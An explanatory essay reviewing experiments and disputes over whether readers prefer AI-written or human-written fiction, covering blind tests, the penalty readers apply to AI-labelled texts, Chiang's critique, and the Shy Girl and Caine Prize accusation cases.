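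This argument has less force against someone who thinks fiction should do more than please on a first reading. A story can be enjoyable but forgettable, and none of these experiments asked people a month later what they remembered. Ratings taken straight after reading would probably favour a story whose meaning is explicit over one that readers keep thinking about afterwards. This concern is stronger if the ease-of-reading explanation is correct, because the ratings would then partly measure how little effort a story took to read.

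Weisberg doesn't draw the strong conclusion either, and thinks writing has purposes besides the finished product, including self-expression and reflection. Luke Kennard, who teaches creative writing at the University of Birmingham, calls AI an existential threat and objects to the stolen books in its training data and the damage that data centres do. Those may be good reasons to refuse AI fiction, but they don't bear on whether people enjoy it. Lawrence accepts that readers preferred the AI stories but still doesn't intend to read AI fiction for pleasure.

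### Few stories, short texts, paid readers

The most serious weakness of the Villanova study is that it used only six stories. With 1,682 readers, about 280 people read each one, so the researchers know quite precisely what readers thought of those six, but much less about human and ChatGPT stories in general. Even if ChatGPT's story beat the human one in all three pairs, that could easily be luck in the choice of stories, since three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight. Adding more readers would not make that kind of luck less likely.

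Appel and colleagues instead used 200 stories, half by students and half by ChatGPT. Each story had only about two readers, but no single story could sway the result. Their readers enjoyed both kinds equally, so the two experiments together are good evidence that general readers enjoy model stories about as much as ordinary human ones. The evidence that they enjoy model stories more comes from fewer stories.

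Another limit is length, since a few hundred words can show a model's command of sentences but hardly test whether it can sustain a plot and a set of characters. A single short text also can't show repetition over many pages, which bothers critics most. The closest evidence on whole books comes from sales. Holloway describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles by Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also led the fine-tuning experiment. The titles with signs of AI generation sold less than the human ones. Readers of whole books may notice something that readers of single pages miss. But people who use AI to write books may also publish in haste, with poor covers and no existing audience, and sales figures alone can't separate the two explanations.

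It also matters which human writing the models beat. A blind test can't use a story that its readers will recognise, which rules out much of the most admired fiction. The remaining human stories may be good, but a win over three little-known stories doesn't show that a model would beat a magazine's best. The tests with Moravia and with Lawrence's colleagues partly answer this objection, though one had 20 readers and the other used page-long stories. In the data that Marco and colleagues collected, models almost never beat New Yorker stories, though those were early models and the readers were experts.

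People on Prolific read for money and earn more per hour if they finish sooner, so they are likely to judge a clear story more kindly than someone who has chosen to spend an evening on a difficult one. This objection is weaker than it was, because Lawrence's readers were volunteers, as presumably were most of the 86,000 people who took the New York Times quiz, and both groups favoured the AI texts. But they were taking a quiz about AI, reading short texts and thinking about who wrote what, which isn't how people usually read either.

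Newer models might shift readers' preferences in either direction. There seem to be no blind reader tests yet of fiction by models released in the second half of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The most recent tests are the New York Times quiz, which used a Claude model from early 2026, and Lawrence's test of GPT-5. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), a radio item from 2 December, presented Sears and Weisberg's work as the new research on the question.

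## The case that readers want a human author

Some people think that part of the enjoyment of reading is contact with someone who meant something by the words, and that a blind comparison removes this part by hiding who wrote the text. On this view, a reader who learns that no person wrote a story loses something even if every sentence stays the same, however well the model writes.

### Choices and intentions

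The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes the best-known version of this case in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024). He gives two arguments, and only the first is about quality.

Chiang's first argument is that art comes from making many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand, while a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred, so the program must fill in the rest. It can average what other writers have done, which gives bland prose, or copy one writer, which gives derivative prose. Chiang allows that some people put in far more. The film director Bennett Miller generated over a hundred thousand images with an early version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to choose twenty for an exhibition. Chiang thinks someone who gave such a program tens of thousands of words of instructions could deserve to be called an artist.

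If this argument is right, model prose should be dull, but the evidence is mixed. Eighteen professional writers found many clichés in the default prose of 2024 models, but expert readers preferred a fine-tuned GPT-4o's imitations of famous authors to imitations by trained writers. Because both sets were imitations, the result doesn't answer Chiang's complaint that mimicry is derivative.

The second argument is that language requires an intention to communicate. Chiang says ChatGPT has no such intention because it feels nothing and wants nothing, so its sentences only look like language. It can print "I am happy to see you" without being happy to see anyone, while a dog can communicate that it is happy to see you without any words. Chiang compares a reader who senses a mind behind ChatGPT's text to a bird that mistakes the spots on a butterfly's wings for a predator's eyes. He also sees a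 novel as an act of communication between an author and an audience, and thinks its worth comes partly from the life of the person who wrote it.

This also answers the common defence that most human writing is unoriginal too. "I'm sorry" is unoriginal, but it still matters when the speaker is sorry. Chiang's other example is a commercial from the 2024 Olympics in which a father uses Google's Gemini model to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew the commercial after a backlash. Nobody expects a child's fan letter to be well written, so viewers can't have been objecting to the prose.

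Even if Chiang is right that a model has nothing like an intention when it writes, his argument concerns what a text is worth, which can differ from how much readers enjoy it. The bird reacts to the spots exactly as it would to real eyes. Likewise, a reader who doesn't know where a story came from can enjoy it fully, though in Chiang's terms that reader has been fooled.

### The sunset

*LLMs and Literature*, an essay cross-posted from Substack, responds to Chiang by comparing text to a sunset over a lake, which can stir all sorts of feelings though nobody intended anything by it. The essayist asks why beauty in text should need someone behind it when beauty in nature doesn't. On this view, good writing makes a reader think or feel, and a text that reliably does so has literary value however it came about. The essayist also argues that a writer doesn't need to be irritated to write convincingly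 about irritation, but agrees with the critics that a text doesn't gain literary value merely because people can't tell it from a human one.

A sunset shows that people can be moved without anyone meaning to move them, but it is less clear that stories move people in the same way. People don't take a sunset as a comment on their own lives, whereas a reader who finds their private shame described exactly in a novel may be comforted that someone else has felt it. If a language model wrote the novel, that comfort is partly mistaken, but not entirely, because the model learned to write about shame from people who had felt it.

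Chiang's examples are an apology, a greeting and a fan letter, which are all sincere speech and worth little if the speaker doesn't mean them. Fiction doesn't depend on sincerity in the same way. Readers can be moved by a narrator's apology even though they know nobody in the real world is sorry. So Chiang's argument looks strong for a memoir of bereavement, where readers want to know that the death happened, and much weaker for a detective story, where they don't expect the author to have lived through the events. Most literary fiction probably falls in between, because readers enjoy the invention and also care what the author thinks about people.

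Under the essayist's definition, experiments can also address the question. If good writing is writing that makes readers feel something, then a text is worth less to readers who feel less once they know a model wrote it. The essayist reports being moved by AI writing while knowing its origin, but other readers may not be.

### The same text under two labels

Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of experiments on how AI labels affect readers' ratings, and published them as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. There were sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. In nearly all of them, people read a poem or short story by ChatGPT, labeled as written by either AI or a person, and then rated it.

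According to the University of Michigan, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and the researchers spent much of that time trying to make the penalty go away. PsyPost describes five groups of attempts:

| What the researchers tried | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the text: first or third person, poetry or prose, the mood, and human, animal, alien or robot characters | 5 | Nothing reduced the penalty consistently |
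| Asking readers to judge the text as art, or for qualities such as coherence | 1 | Both groups marked the AI text down |
| Describing what AI can do, or giving the AI a name and a gender | 5 | Nothing reliably reduced the penalty |
| Checking whether the label gave readers mixed feelings | 2 | It didn't, and ratings simply fell |
| Saying that a person wrote the text with AI's help | 3 | Readers judged it about as harshly as AI's work alone |

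In one experiment, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, and in another it was larger when the AI had a human name and a picture. Neither result replicated, as one would expect if they were chance findings in such a long series of experiments.

The most telling evidence comes from the last experiment, in which the researchers replaced ChatGPT's texts with five human stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Readers rated these lower too when told that AI had written them or helped write them. The lower ratings therefore can't be a reaction to the faults of model prose.

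Perceived authenticity explained the penalty best. In every experiment where researchers measured it, readers found the AI-labelled text less authentic, and once the analysis controlled for this, the label had no clear effect of its own. That fits Chiang's idea that readers want someone to be speaking to them. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, and someone who dislikes a story may call it inauthentic for that reason.

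The 6.2% penalty is also rather small if contact with an author is a large part of reading. If most of the pleasure came from that contact, ratings should have fallen much further. The penalty is larger than the 3% or so that Sears and Weisberg found, but only about the size of the lead that ChatGPT's stories had over human ones in their study.

There is good reason to think the experiments understate the effect, because most of them identified the human author only as "a participant in a prior study". Readers have little contact with an anonymous stranger who wrote a page for a survey, so they lose little if the author is a model instead. They would presumably mind more if a model had replaced a novelist they had read for twenty years, but nobody seems to have measured that.

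### Paying to reach the ending

Abel and Johnson used a real author, Jason Brown, and everyone read a short biography of him before the story. Labeling the story as AI-written lowered ratings most on how authentic the narrator sounded, whether the story deserved a place in a top literary journal, and how atmospheric it was. The average authenticity rating fell from about 6.9 to 6.1 on a 0 to 10 scale.

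The label also changed what people thought the story was about. In the story, a professor is stuck on a novel and has a student who used AI for an assignment. Among readers who believed Brown wrote it, 35% expected the professor to end up using AI too, compared with about 43% of those who believed ChatGPT wrote it. The ChatGPT group also expected him to be happier with the result. Readers seem to have considered what the named author would want to say, even when that author was a chatbot. This supports the idea that people read to find out what someone means, but it also shows that they will imagine a speaker where Chiang says there is none.

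The AI label hardly changed readers' behaviour. The two groups offered almost the same amount of money for the ending, and both offered a little over two minutes of typing, with a difference of under three seconds. The AI group spent only about four seconds less on the first half, out of more than two and a half minutes. However, 86% of those who thought Brown was the author could remember a detail of the story, against about 80% of the AI group, which is a small sign that the label had some effect.

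Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what they choose when they have to give something up a revealed preference. When Abel and Johnson asked readers whether a different author would have changed their offer, 61.9% said no, 36.6% said they would have paid more for human writing, and 1.5% would have paid more for AI writing. Of those who favoured human writing, 81% said it was more meaningful, which is close to Chiang's reason. Many also had reasons unrelated to the reading itself, with 64% concerned about writers' livelihoods and about a third concerned about the ethics or environmental effects of AI. Stated and revealed preferences diverged most among those who favoured human writing. In that group, readers with the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those without it, but offered about the same amount of money.

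It is tempting to conclude that the preference for human authors is just talk. In Abel and Johnson (2025), in *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, the researchers come close to this, writing that many people seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are. But the experiment may be too blunt to support that. Across all the participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher. The label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, so one would expect offers to fall by only

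0.28 × 4.8 ≈ 1.3 cents.

The measured fall was 0.2 cents, with a margin of error of about 2.5 cents either way. The data fit a penalty of 1.3 cents about as well as they fit no penalty, but they rule out a large one.

The offers may also measure something other than respect for the author, because someone halfway through a story can want to know how it ends even if they think little of the writing. The stakes were small and the choice was private, whereas Abel and Johnson point out that people often buy books partly for what the choice expresses. In one experiment, Berg, Raj and Seamans let people give up ten cents to read another piece, and the label made no clear difference there either.

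Both findings can be true of the same person, who thinks less of a story because a machine wrote it but still wants to finish it. The case for a human author therefore describes fairly well how people judge what they read, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting that they will refuse to read fiction written by models. Abel and Johnson suggest that the market could split, as it did for handmade goods after mass production, with some buyers paying extra for how something was made and the rest considering only the product and its price.

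### The withdrawal of "Shy Girl"

Publishers and prize organisers already act as if readers care a good deal about authorship. In March 2026, Hachette, one of the largest American publishers, cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over allegations of AI use. It also discontinued the British edition, which it had released in November 2025 and which had sold almost 2,000 copies, Paul Glynn reports for the BBC in *Publisher cancels horror novel's release over AI claims*. A day earlier, The New York Times had presented Hachette with evidence that the newspaper said pointed to AI. Ballard, who had first published the book herself in February 2025, denies using AI to write it and says that a hired editor used it, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026).

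The Washington Times (2026) reports that the novel had positive reviews and thousands of ratings on the book review site Goodreads before many readers began to voice suspicions. By the time Hachette acted, readers had been complaining for months about the prose and a lack of depth, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026). People may have thought less of the same book once they suspected a machine wrote it, which would be the label penalty occurring outside the laboratory. But the later readers may have been harder to please, or suspicion may have led people to notice faults that were always there. Hachette explained its decision as a commitment to "original creative expression and storytelling", which concerns how the book was written rather than whether people enjoyed it.

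### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story, "The Blue Fighter". Days later The Atlantic published an article suggesting that AI had probably written the story. The article was by Vara, the novelist whose friends had mistaken her prose for a model's. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn’t It?* (2026) reports that an editor at The Atlantic had first run the story through Pangram, a program that estimates whether text is AI-generated, and that Pangram flagged almost all of the story. It classed every earlier Caine-winning story, and Kundizeza's other work, as entirely human.

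Kundizeza denied the allegation on X. According to Farai Mutsaka's Associated Press report, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), he said the story was entirely his own work and reflected his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil. He also objected to the idea that a writer must always write in one style. The prize's trustees then ran a month-long review. They interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the files. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, there were four drafts, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing between them. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the trustees confirmed the award on 11 November. From 2027, publishers who submit stories and all shortlisted writers must make a declaration about AI use.

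AllAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) reports that Vara called the story "maudlin and full of tired tropes". She may be right, since human writers produce tropes too. But The Atlantic asked her to look into the story after the software had flagged it, so she probably judged it knowing it had been labelled machine-written, and the experiments show that people rate a text lower when it carries that label, whoever wrote it.

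Some critics think suspicion falls most easily on styles the accusers don't know well. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees and is herself Zimbabwean, remarked that the accusers came from outside. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that every writer accused in the year's prize disputes was nonwhite. Ghosal (2026), in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, develops the argument from an earlier case, in which people accused the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI for a story that won a regional Commonwealth Short Story Prize. A New Yorker critic had found the clichés of "postcolonial melodrama" in that story. Ghosal replies that American literary taste has favoured restraint since at least the 1980s. Writers from marginalised communities often can't assume that readers know their world, so some write out history and feeling in full, and reviewers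 call the result melodrama. If critics also treat lush, emotional prose as a sign of AI, these writers come under suspicion for their style. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, adds that detection software is unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English.

The evidence for bias is suggestive but incomplete. The Caine Prize is only for African writing, so any dispute over its winners involves African writers. If Pangram simply mistook African prose for a machine's, it should have flagged some of the earlier winners. It can still be wrong about a single story, and if the trustees' review is right, it was wrong about this one. Bias could also enter before any software runs, when people choose which prizes to check and judge which styles seem odd.

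Mistaking human writing for AI writing matters more if readers do want a human author. Few readers can reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a short text, so they rely on style, reputation or an accusation in a magazine. In the last of Berg, Raj and Seamans's experiments, a false AI label lowered readers' opinion of prize-winning human stories. An unfounded suspicion could do the same to a writer's published work.

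## Whether expert and general readers want different things

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked trained writers and ordinary graduates to judge which excerpt was better written in the same set of pairs, each with one excerpt by a human and one by a model. The trained writers usually picked the human excerpt, while the graduates picked the model's more often than not. Neither group knew who had written what, so labels can't explain the disagreement. Critics of model prose and people who say that readers like it can both cite this experiment, and which side has the better claim depends on what the two groups were responding to.

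### One set of excerpts, opposite verdicts

For each of 50 authors, three MFA-trained writers each wrote an imitation of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 excerpts from the same instructions, and the researchers paired these with the 150 human ones. Three expert readers and 19 general readers judged every pair. For quality, they saw only the two excerpts and picked the better written one. For style, they also saw a passage by the real author and picked the excerpt closer to its voice. They had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or had AI write their reasons.

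In a second round, each of the 30 fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o wrote one excerpt in its own author's style. Readers compared that excerpt with all three human imitations of the same author. The table gives the odds ratios, followed by the share of choices that went to the model's text.

| Model text | Question | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prompted models | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
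| Three prompted models | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the models were only prompted, general readers found their imitations about as close to the original style as the human ones, and better written. After fine-tuning, experts also favoured the models' imitations, though general readers favoured them by a wider margin.

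Experts also agreed with one another more than general readers did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers. On style, it was 0.58 and 0.10. A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers who saw the same pair picked the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. General readers leaned towards model prose on average, but they agreed little on which excerpts were better.

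After fine-tuning, the experts' agreement on quality rose to 0.67, while the general readers' stayed low at 0.12. On style, agreement was 0.54 among experts and 0.26 among general readers. Overall, the experts chose model and human excerpts about equally often, but they mostly agreed on which excerpt in a given pair was better. This suggests that they were judging the individual excerpts, not splitting into those who liked the model's style and those who didn't.

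### From odds ratios to choices

The shares in the table follow from the ratios. If readers pick the model's text at a rate p, the odds of picking it are p / (1 − p). The odds of picking the human text are the same fraction turned upside down. Dividing the model's odds by the human's therefore squares the fraction:

OR = (p / (1 − p))²

Solving for p gives the choice rate:

p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

For the experts' judgments of the fine-tuned models, the square root of 1.87 is about 1.37, and 1.37 ÷ 2.37 is 58%. For their judgments of the prompted models, the square root of 0.13 is about 0.361, and 0.361 ÷ 1.361 is about 27%.

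The paper also reports choice rates directly, which lets us check the formula. For the fine-tuned models, it reports 57.8% among experts and 69.9% among general readers, and both match the formula's results. For the prompted models, it reports experts' rates of 19.3% for GPT-4o, 43.3% for Claude and 19.3% for Gemini, which average 27.3%. This differs slightly from the formula's result because the published ratio averages the three models on a logarithmic scale.

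The conversion matters because these ratios are easy to mistake for ordinary odds. Read as odds, they would mean that experts picked the fine-tuned text 65% of the time and the prompted text only 12% of the time. The paper reports that experts had a six- to eight-fold preference for human excerpts over the prompted models' text. That is correct for the ratio, but on quality the experts picked the human excerpt only about 2.7 times as often as the model's.

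The experts did not dislike all the models equally. Claude's excerpts won 43% of the experts' quality judgements, with a margin of error from 33% to 54%, so an even split is possible. The low average is mainly due to GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o was the only model tested both with and without fine-tuning, so it is the best guide to what fine-tuning changed. With fine-tuning, its share of quality choices rose from 19% to 58% among experts and from 62% to 70% among general readers. The comparison is rough because the prompted figures cover 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30, but most of the change was clearly among the experts.

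### What the fine-tuned models beat

The experts did prefer the fine-tuned text, but only narrowly. The ratio of 1.87 has a margin of error from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choice rates from 52% to 63%. The result rests on 270 expert judgements of only 30 model excerpts. The analysis accounts for each reader judging several pairs but not for the small number of excerpts, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

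Among all readers, the model's share of votes for quality ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed, and it was above half for 28 of the 30 authors. Seven in every eight of these votes came from general readers, so the figures are weak evidence of what experts prefer. The amount of an author's work used in training made no visible difference to the model's share.

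The fine-tuned models had some advantages over the writers. They were trained on an author's complete works, while the writers received 20 excerpts, though many had presumably read more. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and logical errors in the fine-tuned models' text, and the researchers generated a new excerpt in the rare cases when one omitted required content. These fixes seem unlikely to make a poor excerpt good, but the experts' preferences were only eight percentage points from an even split, so minor help could matter.

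According to Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* (2026), creative writing students liked AI imitations of authors such as Junot Díaz better than the originals, or found the two indistinguishable. This overstates the result, because the experiment compared the AI text with imitations by other trained writers. The real author's passage appeared only in the style test, as a model to match. The experiment can't show whether readers would prefer a fine-tuned model's writing to Díaz's.

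### Clichés and the detector

The researchers also ran the excerpts through Pangram, the detection program in the Caine Prize dispute. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, 3% (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. A second program, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

They then asked whether readers dislike the features that mark text as model-written. With the prompted models, experts were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detector score. This largely repeats the finding that experts preferred human text, because the detector gave high scores to almost all the prompted models' excerpts and almost none of the human ones.

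To help explain the link between detector scores and experts' choices, the researchers measured cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to clichés. Claude 4.1 Opus listed possible clichés, and only those that two of the researchers separately accepted were counted. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link, and adding the researchers' two other measures of style raised this to 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the contribution of clichés fell to 1.3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

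Clichés are therefore part of what experts disliked, but about three quarters of the link remains unexplained. Some of the rest may come from faults harder to count, such as muddled metaphors and needless explanation, which the eighteen editors also marked often. General readers did not mark down text the detector flagged, whether or not the model had been fine-tuned.

The experts' written reasons show more clearly what bothered them. In one task, the writers and models had to imitate Tony Tulathimutte in a scene where a man called Kant comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows. He dreads the replies, but they turn out to be mild and friendly. The prompted GPT-4o's version compared his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and ended by calling this a hero's journey with no villain. All three experts chose the human version.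 One asked why technicolor would "unspool", and another complained that the ending explained what the paragraph had already shown.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o told the same scene in the voice of someone who spends too much time online, with the replies amounting to a "turbocharged Like button". All three experts preferred it to the same human excerpt. An expert had praised that excerpt for its restraint in the first comparison, but in the second an expert found it "very distant and expository". The experts' judgments of a text depended on what it was compared with, as one would expect when people must choose between two excerpts, so their choices don't measure quality on a fixed scale.

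### What each group responds to

Marco and colleagues studied which features of a text matter to which readers. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, spread of themes and emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had rated higher. A program with no information about who was an expert then sorted the readers into two groups by which features helped the prediction most.

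The groups still matched expertise fairly well. Most lay readers fell into a group that the researchers call surface-focused, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. In one of the lay datasets, readers tended to favour the model's texts, which had longer sentences with more clauses but easier words. Most critics and professional writers fell into the "holistic" group, whose choices depended more on the variety of themes, sentence rhythm, the range of rhetorical devices and how feeling changes through a story. Literature students were split between the groups.

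The difference is clearest in emotional tone. On a scale where 0 is neutral and higher numbers are more positive, GPT-4's imaginary film synopses averaged 0.78 and those of the novelist Patricio Pron averaged 0.05. GPT-4's tone also varied much less within each synopsis, and its neighbouring sentences were closer in meaning. The critics strongly preferred Pron's synopses. Their preference is consistent with Vara's complaint about an upbeat and predictable voice, and with the objections of experts who disliked having the point of a scene explained to them.

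This account of what separates the two groups is plausible, but the evidence has a serious gap because the lay readers and the critics never judged the same stories. Many of the lay readers were business students who rated film synopses of about 80 words, while some of the critics rated stories from The New Yorker. If every text in a set has a similar spread of themes, that feature can't predict anyone's choice, however much readers care about it. The groups the program found may therefore reflect differences between the datasets as much as differences between the readers. There were also only 13 critics and professional writers, compared with 78 lay readers.

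Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment fills part of this gap, because expert and general readers judged the same pairs and still disagreed. This supports the claim that expertise matters, but it can't confirm the particular list of features.

### Prose that divides its readers

Readers with literary training don't always prefer the human text. Asano and Bastos recruited 58 readers of Japanese fiction who had studied literature or creative writing, or worked in the field. In the summer of 2024, each read the openings of 25 stories and ranked four endings for each story. The original author wrote one ending. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote another from the opening alone and a third from detailed instructions. The fourth combined ChatGPT's writing with the original author's editing.

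An ending scored 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, so random rankings would give each version an average total of 137.5 over the 25 stories. The edited AI endings averaged 145.0, the original human endings 139.6, the endings from detailed instructions 134.6 and those from the bare request 130.7. The gap between the best and worst versions is small, at 14.3 points, or about 0.57 points a story, a fifth of one place in the ranking. The only clearly significant difference was between the edited AI endings and those from the bare request.

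A group of trained readers showed no reliable preference for the original endings over any of ChatGPT's. One reason may be that ChatGPT was continuing a human writer's opening, which had already set the voice, characters and situation. The original endings were also at a disadvantage because some came from longer works and seemed to skip parts of the plot. The group was also broader than Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts and included amateurs and students.

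The versions differed more in how much they divided readers. The original endings drew some of the highest scores and some of the lowest, while the edited AI endings drew few of either. Seven participants later joined group discussions, where some called the edited AI endings natural and polished but not very original. Some of the seven had ranked the original last because they disliked its style. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI made the prose more consistently acceptable without making it better. The finding about originality is weaker than the one about spread because it comes only from those discussions.

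Blind tests may underrate distinctive human writing even when every reader answers honestly. Suppose a quarter of readers love a story and the rest dislike it, while everyone finds a second story quite good. The second story will win on average and in most head-to-head votes. But outside experiments, people choose what to read, and the quarter who love the first story can find more by the same author. Blind tests remove that advantage by giving texts to readers at random.

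### Kitsch that readers enjoy

General readers might like model prose because they don't notice what bothers the experts. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, give some reason to doubt this. Kitsch is work that looks like art but aims mainly at mass appeal. They take three criteria for it from the philosopher Tomas Kulka:

- It appeals to stock emotions, such as love, nostalgia or family feeling, which nearly everyone shares.
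- It makes its subject instantly recognisable, so its execution must be competent and its style conventional.
- It adds little to what people already feel or think about the subject, and so has little artistic value.

They argue that models meet all three criteria almost inevitably because of how developers train them, and that this explains how people can enjoy a text and still find it hollow.

To test whether readers notice, the researchers took ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each one to a short premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In one of the human stories, a man called Tom drinks on a park bench and remembers being drunk in a playground, screaming for his daughter, Bella. In GPT-4o's version, a father called Sam sits in the dark with a bottle of whiskey and his dead daughter's toy lion.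 At the end, he decides that he might honour her memory by changing himself.

In a pilot study, 60 people recruited online read pairs of these stories without knowing their origin and picked the kitschier one. The model's story got 50.7% of the votes. But the participants had very different ideas of what kitsch was and voted accordingly. In the main study, 101 new participants first chose one of four definitions of kitsch and then applied it.

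| What the reader took kitsch to mean | Readers | Judged the model's story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 71% |
| Bad art | 22 | 32% |
| Quirky, for a particular taste | 27 | 42% |

They also said which story they had enjoyed more, and 67% of the votes went to GPT-4o's. The figure was between about 60% and 72% for every definition people had chosen. The overall figure is close to the 62% of general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment who found the prompted GPT-4o's excerpts better written than the MFA writers'.

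People who took kitsch to mean easy reading preferred the model's story 80% of the time when they found it the kitschier one, and 52% of the time otherwise. People who took kitsch to mean bad art preferred it 29% of the time when they found it kitschier, and 91% of the time otherwise.

The experiment used only one model and ten pairs of stories, and the researchers chose the human stories partly by how kitschy they found them. Klinge and colleagues count only the first two definitions in the table as matching the scholarly meaning, and these correspond to Kulka's first two criteria. The experiment did not test the third criterion. That one is the most damaging, because a story can be emotional and easy to read and still be very good. Most of the participants who thought of kitsch as bad art picked the human story as the kitschier one. The results support the claim that GPT-4o's stories were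 more sentimental and easier to read, but not the claim that they lacked artistic value.

Even so, the largest group, who were not experts, recognised the emotional appeal of the model's stories 85% of the time and were not put off by it. At least with sentimentality, experts and general readers may notice much the same thing but disagree about whether it is a fault.

### Quality, taste or familiarity

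Experts may still be right about the prose, and general readers may be easily pleased. The best evidence for this is that the 28 experts, judging without labels, agreed with each other much more often than the 516 general readers did, which would not happen if quality were only a matter of personal taste. When the experts gave their reasons, they also tended to pick out the same phrases, including GPT-4o's spaghetti noodle.

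However, experts can also agree because they learned the same taste. These experts had also written the human excerpts, so they were comparing a model's prose with the work of people who had much the same training in American MFA programmes. Ghosal's argument that American literary taste has long favoured restraint applies here too, since restraint was one of the things the experts praised. But they preferred the fine-tuned model's loud and profane imitation of Tulathimutte to a colleague's quieter one, so they weren't simply following this taste.

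The experts may also have learned to recognise the habits of AI models. If so, the test was not really blind for them, and some may have marked excerpts down because they suspected a machine. With the prompted models, the correlation between experts' preferences for style and for quality was 0.64. After fine-tuning it fell to 0.39, while for general readers it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the experts noticed signs of AI in the prompted text and that this lowered their opinion of its quality too. We can't tell from the data whether the experts disliked the clichés themselves or disliked them as signs of AI, because in the prompted excerpts they were both.

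Without those habits, even a very experienced reader may be unable to recognize a model's prose. The novelist Karan Mahajan has known Vara's writing for decades, but Literary Hub reports that he could not tell her prose from that of the model trained on her books.

Researchers could test the role of familiarity by having general readers read several dozen model stories over a few weeks and then repeat the blind comparison. If their preferences moved towards the experts', much of the gap would come from exposure, and it should narrow as more people read model prose every day. If their preferences didn't move, literary training or a settled difference in taste would be the better explanation.

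## Whether the answer changes for science writing and translation

A model asked for a short story has to supply both the events and the sentences. In other kinds of writing, a person often does part of this work. A scientist who asks a model to tidy an abstract has already done the research and drafted the text, and someone who has a model translate a novel starts from a finished book. If model prose disappoints people mainly because models contribute little of substance, it should do better in these cases. Readers who only want information may also tolerate a bland voice.

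A model can polish a person's sentences or write new ones from their material. People call both "AI-assisted writing", but polished text keeps much of its author's wording, while newly written text may keep none.

### Three versions of the same abstract

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written abstracts with two kinds of model-written ones. The study used 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT, so the original abstracts were almost certainly human. For each paper, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrote one abstract by rewriting the original and another from the paper's full text. The 69 readers had training or experience in the field. For each of three papers, they rated one abstract in detail, then saw all three versions and picked a favourite.

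Readers picked the LLM-edited abstract 45% of the time, and the human and fully generated ones 27% to 28% each. That looks like good evidence for polishing, but most of it comes from readers who knew what they were looking at. The researchers had told about half of them how each abstract came about, and in that half the edited version won 55% of the choices. The other half showed no significant preference. The informed readers made 107 choices and the uninformed ones 98, so the uninformed readers must have picked the edited version about

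(0.45 × 205 − 0.55 × 107) ÷ 98 ≈ 34%

of the time, which is what random picking among three abstracts would give. They couldn't tell the versions apart either. They took 20 of the 33 fully generated abstracts for purely human work, but only 14 of the 32 human ones.

The readers seem to have liked the idea of a model polishing a human text more than they liked the polish itself. Berg, Raj and Seamans found that readers of poems and stories responded in the opposite way, giving lower ratings to work that a person had supposedly written with AI's help. All of Akpinar and colleagues' readers had used LLMs, and 16 worked for the same technology company as the researchers, so they may have been unusually comfortable with AI-assisted writing. People probably also mind AI's help with an abstract less than its help with a poem.

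The readers' comments suggest that polishing can't make up for missing content. Some praised the edited abstracts for clarity, but more complained that the editing had left gaps, such as missing figures.

### Passages before and after polishing

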